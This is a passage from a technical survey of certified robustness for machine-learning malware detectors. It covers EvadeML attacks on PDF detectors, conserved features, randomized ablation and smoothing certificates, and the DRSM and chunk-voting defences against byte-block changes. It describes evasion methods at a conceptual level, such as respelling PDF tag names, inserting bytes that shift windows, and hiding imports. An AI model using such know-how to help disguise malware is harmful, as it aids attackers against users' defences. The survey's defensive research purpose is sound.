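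This may explain two remarks by Herzog and colleagues that seem to conflict. They call removal and obfuscation feasible, citing DroidBreaker among other work, but they also call removing features without breaking the malware an open problem. Deleting a component that the malware needs is unsolved, and perhaps unsolvable, but keeping the component and hiding its trace is often possible. The detector receives only the extracted strings, so either change takes the file outside the addition-only set.

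### Deleting content from PDF malware

Malicious PDF files are a more direct test, because researchers have attacked PDF detectors by deleting content. A PDF file is a collection of objects that refer to one another, and a structural path is the shortest chain of references from the document's root to an object. For example, the path /OpenAction/JS leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. A detector called SL2013 classifies a file by which of 6,087 common paths it contains. Its successor, Hidost, merges similar paths and uses 961. PDFRate instead uses properties such as file size and keyword counts, and Tong and colleagues studied a version with 135 of these features.

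Tong and colleagues attacked SL2013, Hidost and PDFRate with EvadeML, a tool by Xu, Qi and Evans that randomly inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a file. EvadeML runs each altered file in a sandbox to check that it still behaves maliciously, gets the detector's score, and builds the next round from the most promising files. Tong and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of 48 variants and tried to disguise 100 malicious files. EvadeML succeeded with 84 files against SL2013, 98 against Hidost and 98 against PDFRate.

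Attackers can often delete and rearrange parts of malicious PDFs without stopping the attack. The results don't separate the effect of deletions from that of insertions. The test files are also a favourable sample, because Xu and colleagues had chosen them from 10,980 candidates for reliably triggering the sandbox's malware signatures. A triggered signature shows only that some malicious behaviour survived, not that all of it did.

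Tong and colleagues made a variant of PDFRate that records only whether each feature is zero, and EvadeML failed against it on all 100 files. A plausible reason is that changing whether a feature is present is harder than changing its count. Deleting three of a file's four script tags lowers the count, but the yes-or-no feature changes only when all four are gone.

An attack that only adds features can succeed where one that also deletes them fails. Tong and colleagues retrained the detectors on files that EvadeML had produced, until most of its attacks failed. They then tried MalGAN, which only adds features, and in most cases it evaded the retrained detectors completely. MalGAN changed feature vectors rather than files, but they think an attacker could make the same additions to a real PDF fairly easily.

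### Conserved features

If an attacker can remove only some features, a defender would like to know which ones. Tong and colleagues call a feature conserved if changing it alone destroys the malicious function. They define the term only for yes-or-no features and identify conserved features by experiment.

For each malicious file, they deleted one object at a time and ran the result in the sandbox. If a malware signature still appeared, the file could do without that object's path. They then replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and ran the sandbox again. A path counted as conserved for that file if the signature vanished both times. Since the conserved paths differed between files, they made a common list, dropping a path if the files that could do without it outnumbered those that needed it by at least three to one. A path that 10 files needed and 29 did not could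 therefore stay on the list.

Tong and colleagues found 8 conserved features for SL2013, 7 for Hidost and 4 for the version of PDFRate with yes-or-no features. Most concern scripts, actions that run when the document opens, and the pages themselves. Attackers can't necessarily delete the other 6,079 paths in SL2013, because many of them may never have occurred in the files tested.

Ordinary statistics don't find these features. When Tong and colleagues trained a linear model on SL2013's paths and limited it to eight, three of the eight were conserved, and EvadeML evaded the model easily. The model didn't include all eight conserved paths until it was allowed to use 510. Some of the best statistical signs of malware come from attackers' carelessness, such as leaving out the document's author, and attackers can easily fix these. Bostani likewise argues that detectors resist manipulation better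 when their features reflect what malware does.

A detector that uses only the eight conserved features withstood every EvadeML attack, and so did a detector that flags any PDF containing JavaScript. The JavaScript rule is monotone, so it also has an addition-only certificate, but it is a poor detector. It flags 4% of harmless files and misses the 14% of malicious files that don't use JavaScript. The eight-feature detector missed 11% of malicious files when its threshold was set so that it also flagged 4% of harmless files.

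Tong and colleagues therefore kept all of each detector's features and used the conserved ones to limit a simulated attacker. The simulation starts from the feature vector x_M of a malicious file and looks for a vector x that minimizes

f(x) + λ · Σᵢ (xᵢ − x_M,i)², with xᵢ = x_M,i for every conserved feature i.

Here f(x) is the detector's malware score, and λ is the penalty for changing one binary feature, set to 0.005 in these experiments. Each round added the resulting vectors to the training data as malware and retrained the detector. This attacker can remove any feature outside the short conserved list with the same penalty as adding one, whereas the addition-only attacker can add features without penalty but can't remove any.

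The table shows the share of the 100 malicious files that EvadeML could not get past each detector.

| Detector | Original | Retrained on EvadeML's files | Retrained on simulated attacks | Simulated attacks with conserved features fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SL2013 | 16% | 96% | 62% | 87% |
| Hidost | 2% | 98% | 70% | 100% |
| PDFRate, numeric features | 2% | 96% | 100% | not defined |
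| PDFRate, yes-or-no features | 100% | not needed | 100% | 100% |

Fixing the conserved features clearly helped SL2013 and Hidost in tests, but none of the retrained detectors has a certificate. The choice of conserved features also affected the two detectors differently. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features that involve JavaScript, as an expert might, SL2013 improved to 100% but Hidost fell to 53%.

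Two further attacks showed that conserved features can disappear too. In one, called reverse mimicry, the attacker puts a malicious script into a harmless document instead of altering a malicious one. Tong and colleagues took 500 such files from earlier work and kept the 376 that behaved maliciously in their sandbox. Some of these evaded the detectors that used only conserved features, because their scripts sat on paths too rare to be in the vocabularies of SL2013 and Hidost. The files also lack most features of an ordinary malicious PDF without the attacker deleting anything, because the original document was harmless.

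The other attack respelled seven tag names in an alternative notation that the PDF standard has allowed since version 1.2. The implementation of PDFRate that Tong and colleagues used doesn't decode this notation, so it missed the tags, and the detector built only on PDFRate's conserved features failed on every file. A designer can fix this by decoding names before extracting features, but the example shows that whether a feature is conserved depends on the extractor as well as the malware. Changing the feature would break the malware only if the extractor recognizes every way the malware can write it.

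Surprisingly, the detector retrained with its conserved features fixed still caught 98% of the respelled files. It presumably relied on its other features, most of which an attacker could in principle remove. Tong and colleagues suggest that conserved features may be only part of a solution.

### What an addition-only certificate needs

Researchers often conflate three claims about removing features: that it is impossible, that it is harder than adding them, and that it is harder for a particular feature and a particular attacker. The evidence above is against the claim that removal is impossible, at least as a general claim about static features. It remains plausible that removal is usually harder. For example, adding an unused permission is trivial, but hiding a system call without crashing the app takes careful work.

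Even if removing features is generally harder than adding them, that doesn't support a certificate, because the attacker can pick whichever feature is easiest to remove. In the import example, malware that imports ws2_32.dll (weight 2) and advapi32.dll (weight 1.5) scores 3.5 against a threshold of 2. If its author hides only advapi32.dll, the score falls to 2 and the detector still flags the program. If the author hides only ws2_32.dll, the score falls to 1.5 and the program passes, no matter how hard advapi32.dll would have been to hide. Certificates that allow a limited number of removals can measure how much removal the detector tolerates, but the addition-only certificate doesn't.

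The certificate requires that no change a particular attacker would make lowers any feature the detector uses. This condition is the monotone feature mapping in Gimenez and colleagues' Proposition 1. Showing that features are harder to remove than to add is not enough. If removing a feature takes ten times as much effort as adding one, the condition holds against an attacker who won't make that effort and fails against one who will.

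Gimenez and colleagues also checked the condition empirically. They collected 1,033 programs altered by published attacks and kept only the EMBER features that never decreased in any of them. The share of features kept ranged from none to all, depending on the category. Monotone boosted trees trained on these features withstood every attack in the test, with an AUC of 86.7%, compared with 92.7% on the full feature set. The test attacks came from the same software package as those used to select the features, so the result is weak evidence about attackers with other tools, such as a packer.

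Gimenez and colleagues accept that someone must update the analysis as attackers gain capabilities. A customer of a malware service might satisfy the condition today and violate it after buying a packer. The service's developer, who has the source code and an incentive to keep customers, could hide an import once and send the new version to all of them.

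## Certifying a limited number of added and removed features

An addition-only certificate no longer holds if an attacker removes a feature that the detector uses. Other certificates cover both additions and removals, up to a fixed number of changes. For a vector x of d binary features, the simplest such perturbation set contains every vector that differs from x in at most r features. The attacker may know everything about the detector and choose which features to change. A finer version sets separate limits, r_a for additions and r_d for removals.

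Checking every vector in such a set quickly becomes impractical. With 10,000 features, about 167 billion vectors differ from a given one in exactly three places. Smoothing can certify them all with a few thousand classifier votes.

### Hiding most of the vector

Levine and Feizi (2019) developed randomized ablation for images in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*. Their classifier takes a vote over copies of the image, each with k of the d entries kept at random and the rest hidden.

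Suppose x′ differs from x in r places, and the detector draws the same k positions for both. If none of the changed places is among them, the two copies are identical and get the same label. The vote shares of x and x′ can therefore differ by at most the probability that the draw includes a changed place. There are C(d, k) ways to choose k positions from d, and C(d − r, k) of them avoid all r changes. If μ is the share of malicious votes for x, the share for x′ is at least

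μ − 1 + C(d − r, k) / C(d, k).

If this exceeds one half, the smoothed detector also flags x′. In practice μ is the lower confidence bound from the sampled votes.

A hidden entry should be encoded differently from a zero, because a zero already means that the app lacks the feature. Levine and Feizi encode a pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s) and a hidden pixel as (0, 0). The same encoding would represent a present feature as (1, 0), an absent one as (0, 1) and a hidden one as (0, 0).

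On MNIST, a collection of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, a classifier that kept 45 pixels classified about 97% of images correctly, with a median certified radius of 8 pixels. Keeping only 5 pixels reduced accuracy to about 32%.

### A radius that is too good

Many Android detectors use 10,000 strings. With d = 10,000, k = 50 and μ = 0.99, the fraction in the bound must exceed 0.51. It is 0.511 for r = 133 and 0.509 for r = 134, so the certified radius is 133.

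Now suppose that the app contains 60 of the 10,000 strings. A copy with 50 positions includes an average of 0.3 of them, and about 74% of copies include none. The base classifier mostly receives lists of 50 strings that the app doesn't have, and almost any other small app would produce the same lists. To give this app 99% malicious votes, the classifier would have to label these nearly empty copies malicious, including the same copies from harmless apps.

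A detector with such a certificate is useless. An attacker with 133 changes could replace all 60 strings with any 73 or fewer others, so the perturbation set contains every possible app with at most 73 strings. If the certificate is valid, the detector flags all of these apps, including one with no strings.

Showing the classifier more of the feature vector helps it classify but shrinks the certified radius. Every row of the table uses the same app and μ = 0.99.

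| Positions kept (k) | Present strings shown, on average | Copies showing none of them | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 0.3 | 74% | 133 |
| 500 | 3 | 5% | 13 |
| 2,000 | 12 | under 0.001% | 3 |
| 5,000 | 30 | under 0.001% | 0 |

A detector that gives its classifier half of the feature vector cannot certify even one change. A fifth of the app's strings might be enough to recognise some malware, but the guarantee then covers only three changes.

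### Different noise for present and absent features

Flipping each entry with probability p is another common way to smooth yes-or-no data. Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann (2020), in *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data*, explain why this fails when most entries are zero. They work mainly with graphs, where an entry records whether two nodes are connected. In one graph of 2,810 nodes, flipping entries with p = 0.01 adds about 28 random connections per node, compared with an average of 6 real ones.

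The example app has the same problem. With μ = 0.99, the detector can't certify even one change unless p exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. At that rate, each copy contains nearly all of the app's 60 strings and about 195 that the app doesn't have.

Bojchevski and colleagues use noise that deletes each present feature with probability p₋ and adds each absent one with probability p₊. A designer can set p₋ high and p₊ very low, which hides much of the app's content without adding enough false features to obscure the rest.

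The certificate compares x with an altered vector x′ that has r_a features added and r_d removed. Since the noise acts on each feature separately, only these r_a + r_d features affect how likely a noisy copy is to come from x rather than x′. Bojchevski and colleagues group the copies by how many of these features the noise has flipped relative to x. The ratio of the two likelihoods is constant within each group. The calculation is fast because there are only r_a + r_d + 1 groups, however long the vector is.

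The certifier then assumes the worst base classifier that could have given x its observed vote share. This classifier labels as malicious the copies whose probability under x is highest relative to their probability under x′. If x′ still gets a malicious majority, it would get one with any base classifier that gives x the same vote share.

For the example app, p₋ = 0.8 and p₊ = 0.001 leave 12 of its 60 strings on average and add about 10 false ones. With μ = 0.99, the certificate allows 3 additions, 17 removals, or 1 addition with 16 removals.

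An added string remains in 20% of the altered app's copies but appears by chance in only 0.1% of the original app's copies. If the attacker adds three strings, the noise deletes all three in 0.8³, or 51.2%, of the altered app's copies. In the worst case, the base classifier votes malicious only on those copies, and the share of malicious votes falls to 50.8%. A fourth string would lower it to 41%.

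Removals do less damage because the noise usually deletes the removed string anyway. The original app gets 1% benign votes, and in the worst case these all come from copies missing the removed strings. Each removal makes such copies about 1.25 times as common. After 17 removals, the benign share is at most 44%, and after 18 it could be 55%.

Ablation with k = 2,000 shows the classifier the app's strings as often as the two-probability noise does, and it certifies three changes, whether additions or removals. The two-probability noise improves only on removals, although additions are easier for attackers. Certifying more additions would require noise that adds many more false strings, too many for sparse data.

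A monotone base classifier would remove this weakness. Suppose the detector uses the same random draws for two apps, and the larger app has all of the smaller one's strings plus others. Since a present string survives more often than an absent one appears, each altered copy of the larger app contains the matching copy of the smaller. A monotone classifier therefore gives the larger app at least as many malicious votes, so a certificate for 17 removals would extend to 17 removals plus any number of additions. The detector would presumably lose a lot of accuracy, both from monotonicity and from working on randomly altered copies.

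Giri and colleagues also ablate malware features, but their certificate has a gap. They divide the 2,381 EMBER features into groups of about 50, keep 80% of the groups in each copy, set the others to zero, and add Gaussian noise to a tenth of the remaining features. They then compute the radius as σ · Φ⁻¹(p), where σ is the noise level, p the lower bound on the winning vote share, and Φ⁻¹ the inverse of the normal distribution function. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this formula for noise on every coordinate. In Giri and colleagues' scheme most features get no noise, so it can be possible to tell with certainty which of two vectors a copy came from, and the proof doesn't apply.

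The ablation bound can't support the certificate at these settings because, with about 48 groups and 38 of them visible, a single changed group would appear in 79% of copies. The formula's radius is also small. If all 50 votes agree, p is at most about 0.84 at the paper's 99.9% confidence level. With σ = 0.3, the value in its worked example, the radius is about 0.3 in Euclidean distance. If the features keep their natural units, one extra import changes a count by 1, which exceeds that radius.

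### Counting branches of a PDF

Counting features gives every changed path in a PDF the same weight, although inserting a single page can add hundreds of paths. *On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) counts changed branches of the document instead. The structural paths form a tree, whose branches hold the pages, the metadata, the action that runs when the file opens, and so on. The subtree distance between two PDFs is the number of branches directly under the root that differ, regardless of how much each one differs.

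Chen and colleagues chose Hidost's binary features, each recording whether a structural path is present, because changing one branch can affect only that branch's features. Keyword and page counts like PDFRate's have no such limit, since a single inserted document can raise them arbitrarily. The detector is a neural network with two hidden layers of 200 units, and it takes 3,514 path features that fall under 42 branches. Replacing the entire metadata branch changes at most 4 features, and inserting pages can change 1,195, but both count as distance 1.

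Chen and colleagues define two kinds of property for malicious files. A removal property requires the detector to still flag a file after an attacker deletes any part of a limited number of branches. An insertion property requires the same after the attacker adds any content to a limited number of branches. They certify removals from one or two branches and insertions into one, 41, or all 42 branches. The perturbation sets include broken files, such as a PDF that has lost its exploit or has only half the objects a script needs. Chen and colleagues accept this as long as the false positive rate on harmless PDFs stays low.

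To check a property, Chen and colleagues replace each feature the attacker could change with the interval from 0 to 1 and keep the others fixed. They then pass these intervals through the network layer by layer. For example, if a unit computes 2a − b, with a fixed at 1 and b anywhere between 0 and 1, its value lies between 1 and 2. Plain interval arithmetic treats each occurrence of a feature as independent, so the bounds become too loose when a feature enters a calculation more than once. To get tighter bounds, they use symbolic intervals, which keep values as formulas in the inputs for as long as possible. The property holds for a file if the malicious score stays above the benign score over the whole output range. For insertions into one branch, they check each of the 42 branches separately.

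Ordinary networks often fail such checks, so Chen and colleagues use the same bounds in training. Each step minimises the sum of the ordinary loss and the largest loss that the interval bounds allow anywhere in the set, so the network learns to be both accurate and easy to verify. Training took from 6 to 104 minutes, depending on the property.

The data came from Contagio, a public malware collection, and the table gives results on its test files. Verified accuracy is certified accuracy on the malicious test files only.

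| Detector | False positives | Removal, one branch | Removal, two branches | Insertion, one branch | Insertion, all branches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary network | 0.07% | 90.3% | 49.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Monotone boosted trees (100 trees) | 1.78% | 7.7% | 0% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Branch-deletion ensemble | 0.26% | 97.2% | 7.4% | 99.97% | 0% |
| Network trained on one-branch removal and insertion | 0.56% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 91.9% | 0% |
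| Network trained on insertion into all branches | 1.93% | 62.7% | 6.1% | 91.9% | 99.2% |
| Network trained on all three | 1.89% | 99.0% | 58.6% | 99.0% | 89.0% |

Training the network on both one-branch properties raises its false positives from 7 to 56 per 10,000 harmless files. A mail service that scans a million harmless PDFs would get 5,600 false alarms instead of 700. Protection against unlimited insertion brings the false positive rate to about 1.9%, close to that of the monotone detector, which has the same guarantee by construction. Both detectors must flag a malicious script no matter how much ordinary content surrounds it.

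The ensemble that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline deletes each branch of a file in turn and flags the file if a base network labels any of the resulting versions malicious. If an attacker inserts content into one branch, deleting that branch leaves the same file as deleting it from the original. The attack therefore fails whenever the base network labels the original malicious without that branch. The ensemble has better verified accuracy against one-branch insertion than the specially trained network, and fewer than half as many false positives, but the trained network is much stronger against removals from two branches.

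Monotonicity also makes robustness to removals easy to verify. Deleting a whole branch lowers a monotone score at least as much as deleting any part of it, so one check per branch covers every partial deletion. The monotone detector fails nearly all these checks, which suggests that it depends heavily on a few features within one branch.

In the table, the network trained on insertion into all branches has 99.2% verified accuracy against that insertion but only 91.9% against insertion into one branch, although the one-branch set is contained in the all-branch set. Both numbers can be valid because verified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, but then the robust accuracy for one branch is at least 99.2%.

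The certificates also cover removal and insertion only as separate attacks, so a file with one branch deleted and content inserted into another lies outside both one-branch sets. Moving the exploit from one trigger to another requires both operations. Bojchevski and colleagues' budgets would allow the two together, but they limit the number of individual features changed, and inserted pages can change hundreds at once.

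Chen and colleagues also tested attacks that were not limited to the changes covered by the properties. An enhanced version of EvadeML eventually got all of the test malware past the network trained on one-branch removal and insertion, but it needed up to 475 feature changes, compared with 133 for the ordinary network. Against the monotone detector, an attack that moved the exploit succeeded on every file with at most 10 changes. A combined attack on the network trained on all three properties had succeeded on 56% of the files after three weeks. Training on simple properties made evasion harder, though the certificates do not cover these attacks.

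None of the properties cover reverse mimicry files, which start out as harmless PDFs. The network trained on one-branch removal and insertion missed all 250 such files, and the network trained on all three properties caught 51%.

*CertRob* (Gao and Yan, 2024) applies randomized smoothing to PDF malware. Giri and colleagues report that the method targets attacks on actual documents. They say it constrains the smoothing by feature and prioritizes features using Shapley values, which measure how much each feature contributes to a prediction. Smoothing over features gives a guarantee for feature vectors, so protection against attacks on actual documents also depends on containment.

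### A small movement in every feature

In *Case Study*, presented at the software verification conference FormaliSE, Robinette, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2024) certify a very different set, in which all features may change at once, but each only by a small percentage of its range in the data. They trained three small networks on BODMAS, a dataset of about 134,000 Windows files with the same 2,381 measurements as EMBER, and ran two existing verification tools on 100 test files. The tools try random points in the set to find a counterexample, or track the whole set through the network, and may return "unknown".

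When every feature could change by 0.01% of its range, the tools certified 94 to 100 of the 100 files, depending on the network. At 0.1%, they certified only 19 to 34. When Robinette and colleagues let only the 39 features with continuous values or counts change, the tools certified 96 to 100 files at 0.1%. The researchers conclude that the choice of features matters. It does, but freezing the other 2,342 features also makes the perturbation set much smaller, and a smaller set can't be harder to certify.

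The same percentage of a feature's range can also allow no real change to a program or a very large one. Robinette and colleagues give the example of a feature that ranges from 3 to 567, for which 0.1% allows a movement of 0.56 either way. If the feature is a count, the only whole number in that interval is the original value, so the certificate covers no real change to it. For a feature that runs up to 4.3 billion, 0.1% allows a change of 4.3 million. A single extreme file in the dataset can widen the range, and therefore the perturbation set. Robinette and colleagues recognise the problem for yes-or-no features, where a movement of 0.1% is meaningless, and call for more work on which changes are meaningful.

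### Attackers beyond the budget

The number of added features is a poor description of what limits an attacker. A certificate for three additions doesn't cover a fourth, and attackers rarely have a reason to stop at three. Herzog and colleagues let attackers add up to 100 pieces of harvested code, each of which may bring several strings. A single edit to a program can also add several features and use up a small budget.

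A limit on removals is more plausible, since each one may take work and risk breaking the malware. But a count treats all removals as equally difficult. Deleting a PDF's author field takes a moment and harms nothing, whereas deleting the script that carries the exploit destroys the attack. If hiding some features takes a minute each and hiding others takes an hour, a certificate for 17 removals could correspond to 17 minutes of work or 17 hours. The attacker will choose the quick ones, so the defender should assume 17 minutes. Subtree distance groups related features, but it still counts deleting the metadata the same as deleting the exploit's trigger.

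If an attacker can't alter certain features, the detector can show them in every copy and ablate only the rest. The proof stays the same, and the bound applies to the remaining features, with d equal to their number. Because the base classifier always sees the features the attacker can't alter, the detector would be accurate with far fewer of the others visible, which means a larger certified radius. But if the attacker finds a way to alter even one of the always-visible features, as Tong and colleagues did by respelling tag names, the altered file falls outside the perturbation set.

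## Certifying against one contiguous block of changed bytes

A limit on the number of changed features suits an attacker for whom each change takes effort, but not one who has found 10,000 unused bytes in one part of a program and can fill all of them as easily as ten. For byte-based detectors, researchers have therefore certified robustness to an attacker who may overwrite any one run of up to p consecutive bytes, starting anywhere in the file, with any values. All other bytes and the file's length stay the same.

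Changes of roughly this kind defeat MalConv, an ordinary byte-based detector. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers*, got malicious files past it 94.3% of the time by appending a single block of bytes. Appending makes the file longer, but in MalConv's input the new bytes replace padding.

### Keeping neighbouring bytes together

Levine and Feizi's randomized ablation, which shows the classifier a random selection of entries, treats a block of p changed bytes as p separate changes and ignores the fact that they are adjacent. In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), Levine and Feizi instead show the classifier a group of adjacent pixels, such as a narrow band of columns.

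Suppose an attacker controls a 5 by 5 patch of pixels in a 28 by 28 image. If the classifier is given 45 pixels chosen at random, about 78% of the possible selections include part of the patch. If it is given two adjacent columns (56 pixels), only 6 of the 28 possible positions, or 21%, include any of it. Because there are so few positions, the classifier can evaluate all of them instead of sampling, which is why the method is called de-randomized smoothing.

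*DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method to programs. Its detector cuts the file into non-overlapping windows of w bytes, and a MalConv network labels each window independently. The detector returns the majority label, or malware if there is a tie.

### Counting the windows that a block can touch

A block of p bytes touches the most windows when its first byte is the last byte of a window. The remaining p − 1 bytes then reach into ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ further windows, where the brackets mean rounding up. So the block touches at most

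D = ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ + 1

windows. All the other windows have the same bytes as before and get the same labels. In the worst case, each of the D windows switches from malicious to benign, which takes one vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the margin shrinks by two. If n_m windows vote malicious and n_b vote benign, the verdict stays malicious whenever

n_m − n_b > 2D.

If the example file of 250,000 bytes is cut into 20 windows of 12,500 bytes, and 16 windows vote malicious and 4 benign, the margin is 12 and D can be as large as 5. The largest block that touches at most five windows wherever it starts has 4 × 12,500 + 1 = 50,001 bytes, a fifth of the file. After the worst such attack, the vote is 11 to 9. A block one byte longer could reach a sixth window and force a 10 to 10 tie. With DRSM's rule that ties count as malware, the certificate extends to 62,501 bytes.

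Saha and colleagues use ⌈p/w⌉ + 1 in place of D. The two differ only when p is one more than a multiple of w, so their formula is safe but very slightly pessimistic.

Smaller windows allow a larger certified block if the vote shares stay the same. With 512-byte windows, the file has 489 windows, and a vote of 391 to 98 is still about four to one. D can now be 146, so the certificate covers a block of up to 74,241 bytes, or about 30% of the file. No window size does much better at this vote share, because a block covering 30% of the file can flip 30% of the votes, turning an 80% malicious vote into an even split. Even a unanimous vote can't certify a block of more than about half the file.

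### What DRSM costs, and why small files get no certificate

Saha and colleagues started with a MalConv network trained on EMBER files from 2017. They retrained it on VTFeed, a private collection of 278,000 programs from 2020, and on PACE, which they built in August 2022 from 15,500 harmless programs on download sites such as SourceForge and about as many malicious files. They tested only on PACE. Recent harmless files made a difference, because a MalConv trained only on EMBER and VTFeed had 98.9% accuracy on VTFeed but flagged 12.2% of the harmless programs in PACE.

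Each version of DRSM divides MalConv's 2 MB input into a fixed number of windows, from 4 to 24. The table gives results on the test files. The fourth column covers a block as long as one window, so its length differs in every row. The last column covers a block of 240,000 bytes. D for that block is calculated from the number of windows, and the percentage is the certified accuracy that Saha and colleagues report for that D.

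| Detector | Window, bytes (approx.) | Accuracy | Certified, block of one window | Certified, block of 240,000 bytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MalConv | no windows | 98.6% | none | none |
| MalConv, non-negative weights | no windows | 88.4% | none | none |
| DRSM-4 | 500,000 | 98.2% | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| DRSM-8 | 250,000 | 97.8% | 40.9% | 40.9% |
| DRSM-12 | 167,000 | 95.9% | 46.2% | 32.9% |
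| DRSM-16 | 125,000 | 93.3% | 49.2% | 31.8% |
| DRSM-20 | 100,000 | 91.2% | 52.7% | 38.8% |
| DRSM-24 | 83,000 | 90.2% | 54.0% | 45.1% |

Accuracy falls as the windows shrink because, according to Saha and colleagues, a small window is less likely to contain enough evidence of malice. For a block of fixed size, certified accuracy goes up and down between versions because rounding up to whole windows lowers it more for some versions than others. In their text, Saha and colleagues claim 37% to 64% certified accuracy against a 200 KB change, but their tables support only about 12% to 47%.

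The certified figures are low partly because of file size. A block of just two changed bytes can straddle two windows and change both votes, so a certificate for a block of any useful length needs a margin of at least four votes. Saha and colleagues leave out windows that contain only padding, so the 250,000-byte example file gets one vote in DRSM-4 and DRSM-8 and three in DRSM-24. No version could certify it, even if every window voted malicious. The earlier calculation with 20 windows works only because its windows are sized for the file. DRSM-4 can't certify any harmless file, since a tie goes to malware, and it can certify a malicious one only if all four windows vote malicious.

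### Nine attacks, most of them outside the set

Saha and colleagues also attacked each detector with nine published methods, using 200 malicious files that the detector had already flagged. The table shows how often each attack succeeded. In the first eight rows the attacker knew the base network, while GAMMA only queried the detector.

| Attack | What it changes | MalConv | DRSM-4 | DRSM-8 | DRSM-24 |
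| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Append | 10 KB added at the end | 82.5% | 10.0% | 7.0% | 1.0% |
| Slack | Unused gaps between sections | 79.5% | 22.5% | 25.5% | 1.0% |
| DOS header, partial | One stretch of the old DOS header | 16.5% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 1.0% |
| DOS header, full | All of that header except two values | 49.5% | 41.5% | 41.5% | 1.0% |
| DOS extension | New space inserted after that header | 98.0% | 72.0% | 78.0% | 1.0% |
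| Header fields | Several fields of the main header | 26.5% | 10.0% | 17.0% | 1.0% |
| Disp | Code moved out of many places | 89.5% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 1.0% |
| IPR | Instructions swapped for equivalents throughout the code | 18.0% | 9.5% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| GAMMA | Content from harmless programs added | 24.0% | 4.0% | 1.5% | 1.0% |

A full rewrite of the DOS header changes only a few dozen bytes, but it beat DRSM-8 on 41.5% of the files. One altered window could rarely do that if several windows were voting, so many of the files probably fit into a single window, which decided the result alone. Saha and colleagues suggest that header edits do better against DRSM-8 than against DRSM-4 because they touch more windows. This is hard to accept, since headers normally take up the first few thousand bytes and DRSM-8's first window covers about 250,000.

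DRSM-24 stopped nearly all the attacks, including Disp and IPR, which change code all over the file and lie well outside the certified set. Saha and colleagues think that such attacks weaken when their changes are spread across many windows. The rule for ties probably helps too, because it flags a file with two windows if either one looks malicious, though it must also raise false alarms on small harmless files. None of the nine attacks was designed to defeat voting. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knew the window size could try to alter something in every window, and call this challenging but feasible.

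### Insertions that move everything behind them

The DOS extension attack succeeded on 72% and 78% of files against the two coarsest versions of DRSM, more than any other attack. It inserts bytes near the front of the file, which shifts every later byte toward the end. If an attacker inserts 4,096 bytes after the headers of the example file, each later 12,500-byte window loses its last 4,096 bytes to the next window and gains 4,096 from the previous one. All 20 windows may differ from the originals, but D counts only the few that contain inserted bytes.

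Saha and colleagues include insertions in their threat model, but their proof doesn't account for how an insertion shifts the bytes after it. In their appendix, they give this shift as the probable reason the attack succeeded. DRSM's certificate is valid for overwriting bytes and for appending them at the end of the file, where there are no later bytes to shift.

Gibert, Zizzo and Le (2023), in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors*, also proposed voting over fixed chunks, but certified only against overwritten blocks and appended content. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) extends the guarantee to insertions elsewhere. Before cutting the file into chunks, the detector pads the headers and each section with zeros until their lengths are multiples of the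 chunk size, so every section begins at the start of a chunk. If an attacker inserts a payload between two sections, the payload fills chunks of its own, and the later sections shift later in the file by a whole number of chunks, with their contents divided exactly as before.

The proof covers only content inserted between sections, at the end of an existing section, in a new section or at the end of the file, because an insertion in the middle of a section still shifts the rest of that section. The padding also depends on the section boundaries recorded in the header. The attacker can edit the header, so the detector has to find the same boundaries in the original and modified files.

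An inserted chunk costs the defender less than an overwritten one. It adds a benign vote but leaves the malicious votes alone, so the margin shrinks by one instead of two. For a payload of p bytes and chunks of z bytes, Gibert and colleagues certify a malicious verdict if

n_m ≥ n_b + ⌈p/z⌉ + 1.

This margin is one vote too small. The payload can add as many as ⌈p/z⌉ new chunks and can also change one existing chunk, which reduces the margin by two if its vote flips. Suppose ten chunks of 512 bytes vote malicious and seven vote benign, and the last chunk, one of the ten, has 12 unused bytes. A payload of 600 bytes fills those 12 and two more chunks. The file has the margin of 3 that the formula requires, but the attack can change the vote to 9 malicious and 10 benign. Requiring a margin of ⌈p/z⌉ + 2 fixes the proof. A typical file has hundreds of chunks, so the correction should hardly affect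 the reported percentages.

A new section also needs an entry in the header, and the formula leaves out this second change. Gibert and colleagues give a version for several changes that adds up the chunks affected by each change, and that sum could include the header edit.

### Results with small chunks

Gibert and colleagues used BODMAS programs of at most 1 MB, about 39,000 harmless and 38,000 malicious, and trained on older files than they tested on. Their chunks were 512 to 4,096 bytes long, far smaller than DRSM's windows. With 512-byte chunks and MalConv as the base network, test accuracy was 96.1%, against 97.0% for an ordinary MalConv. This loss is much smaller than DRSM-24's, although each vote uses less than a hundredth as many bytes. Perhaps errors cancel out better across hundreds of weak votes than across three or four stronger ones, but the two experiments used different data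 and file sizes, so they are only roughly comparable.

Gibert and colleagues measured certified accuracy for changes of different sizes, given as a share of the file. For overwritten blocks, it was 93.5% when the block covered 10% of the file, 85.2% at 25%, 40.3% at 45% and, as expected from the counting argument, zero at 50%. For insertions, it was 94.9% when the payload was 10% of the file's size, 85.6% at 50%, 43.1% at 90% and zero at 100%.

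They then attacked 500 malicious files with a genetic algorithm that had access to the detector's score and tried up to 50 rounds of 10 variants. The last column gives the share of files their method certified against changes of the size used.

| Attack | Ordinary MalConv detects | Chunk voting detects | Certified |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 94.2% | 96.8% | |
| 10,000 bytes at the end and in gaps | 85.0% | 95.8% | 95.4% |
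| 4,096 bytes inserted after the headers | 35.6% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Ten sections from harmless programs (GAMMA) | 26.2% | 96.2% | 93.4% |
| Extended gaps between sections | 22.2% | 96.0% | 90.4% |
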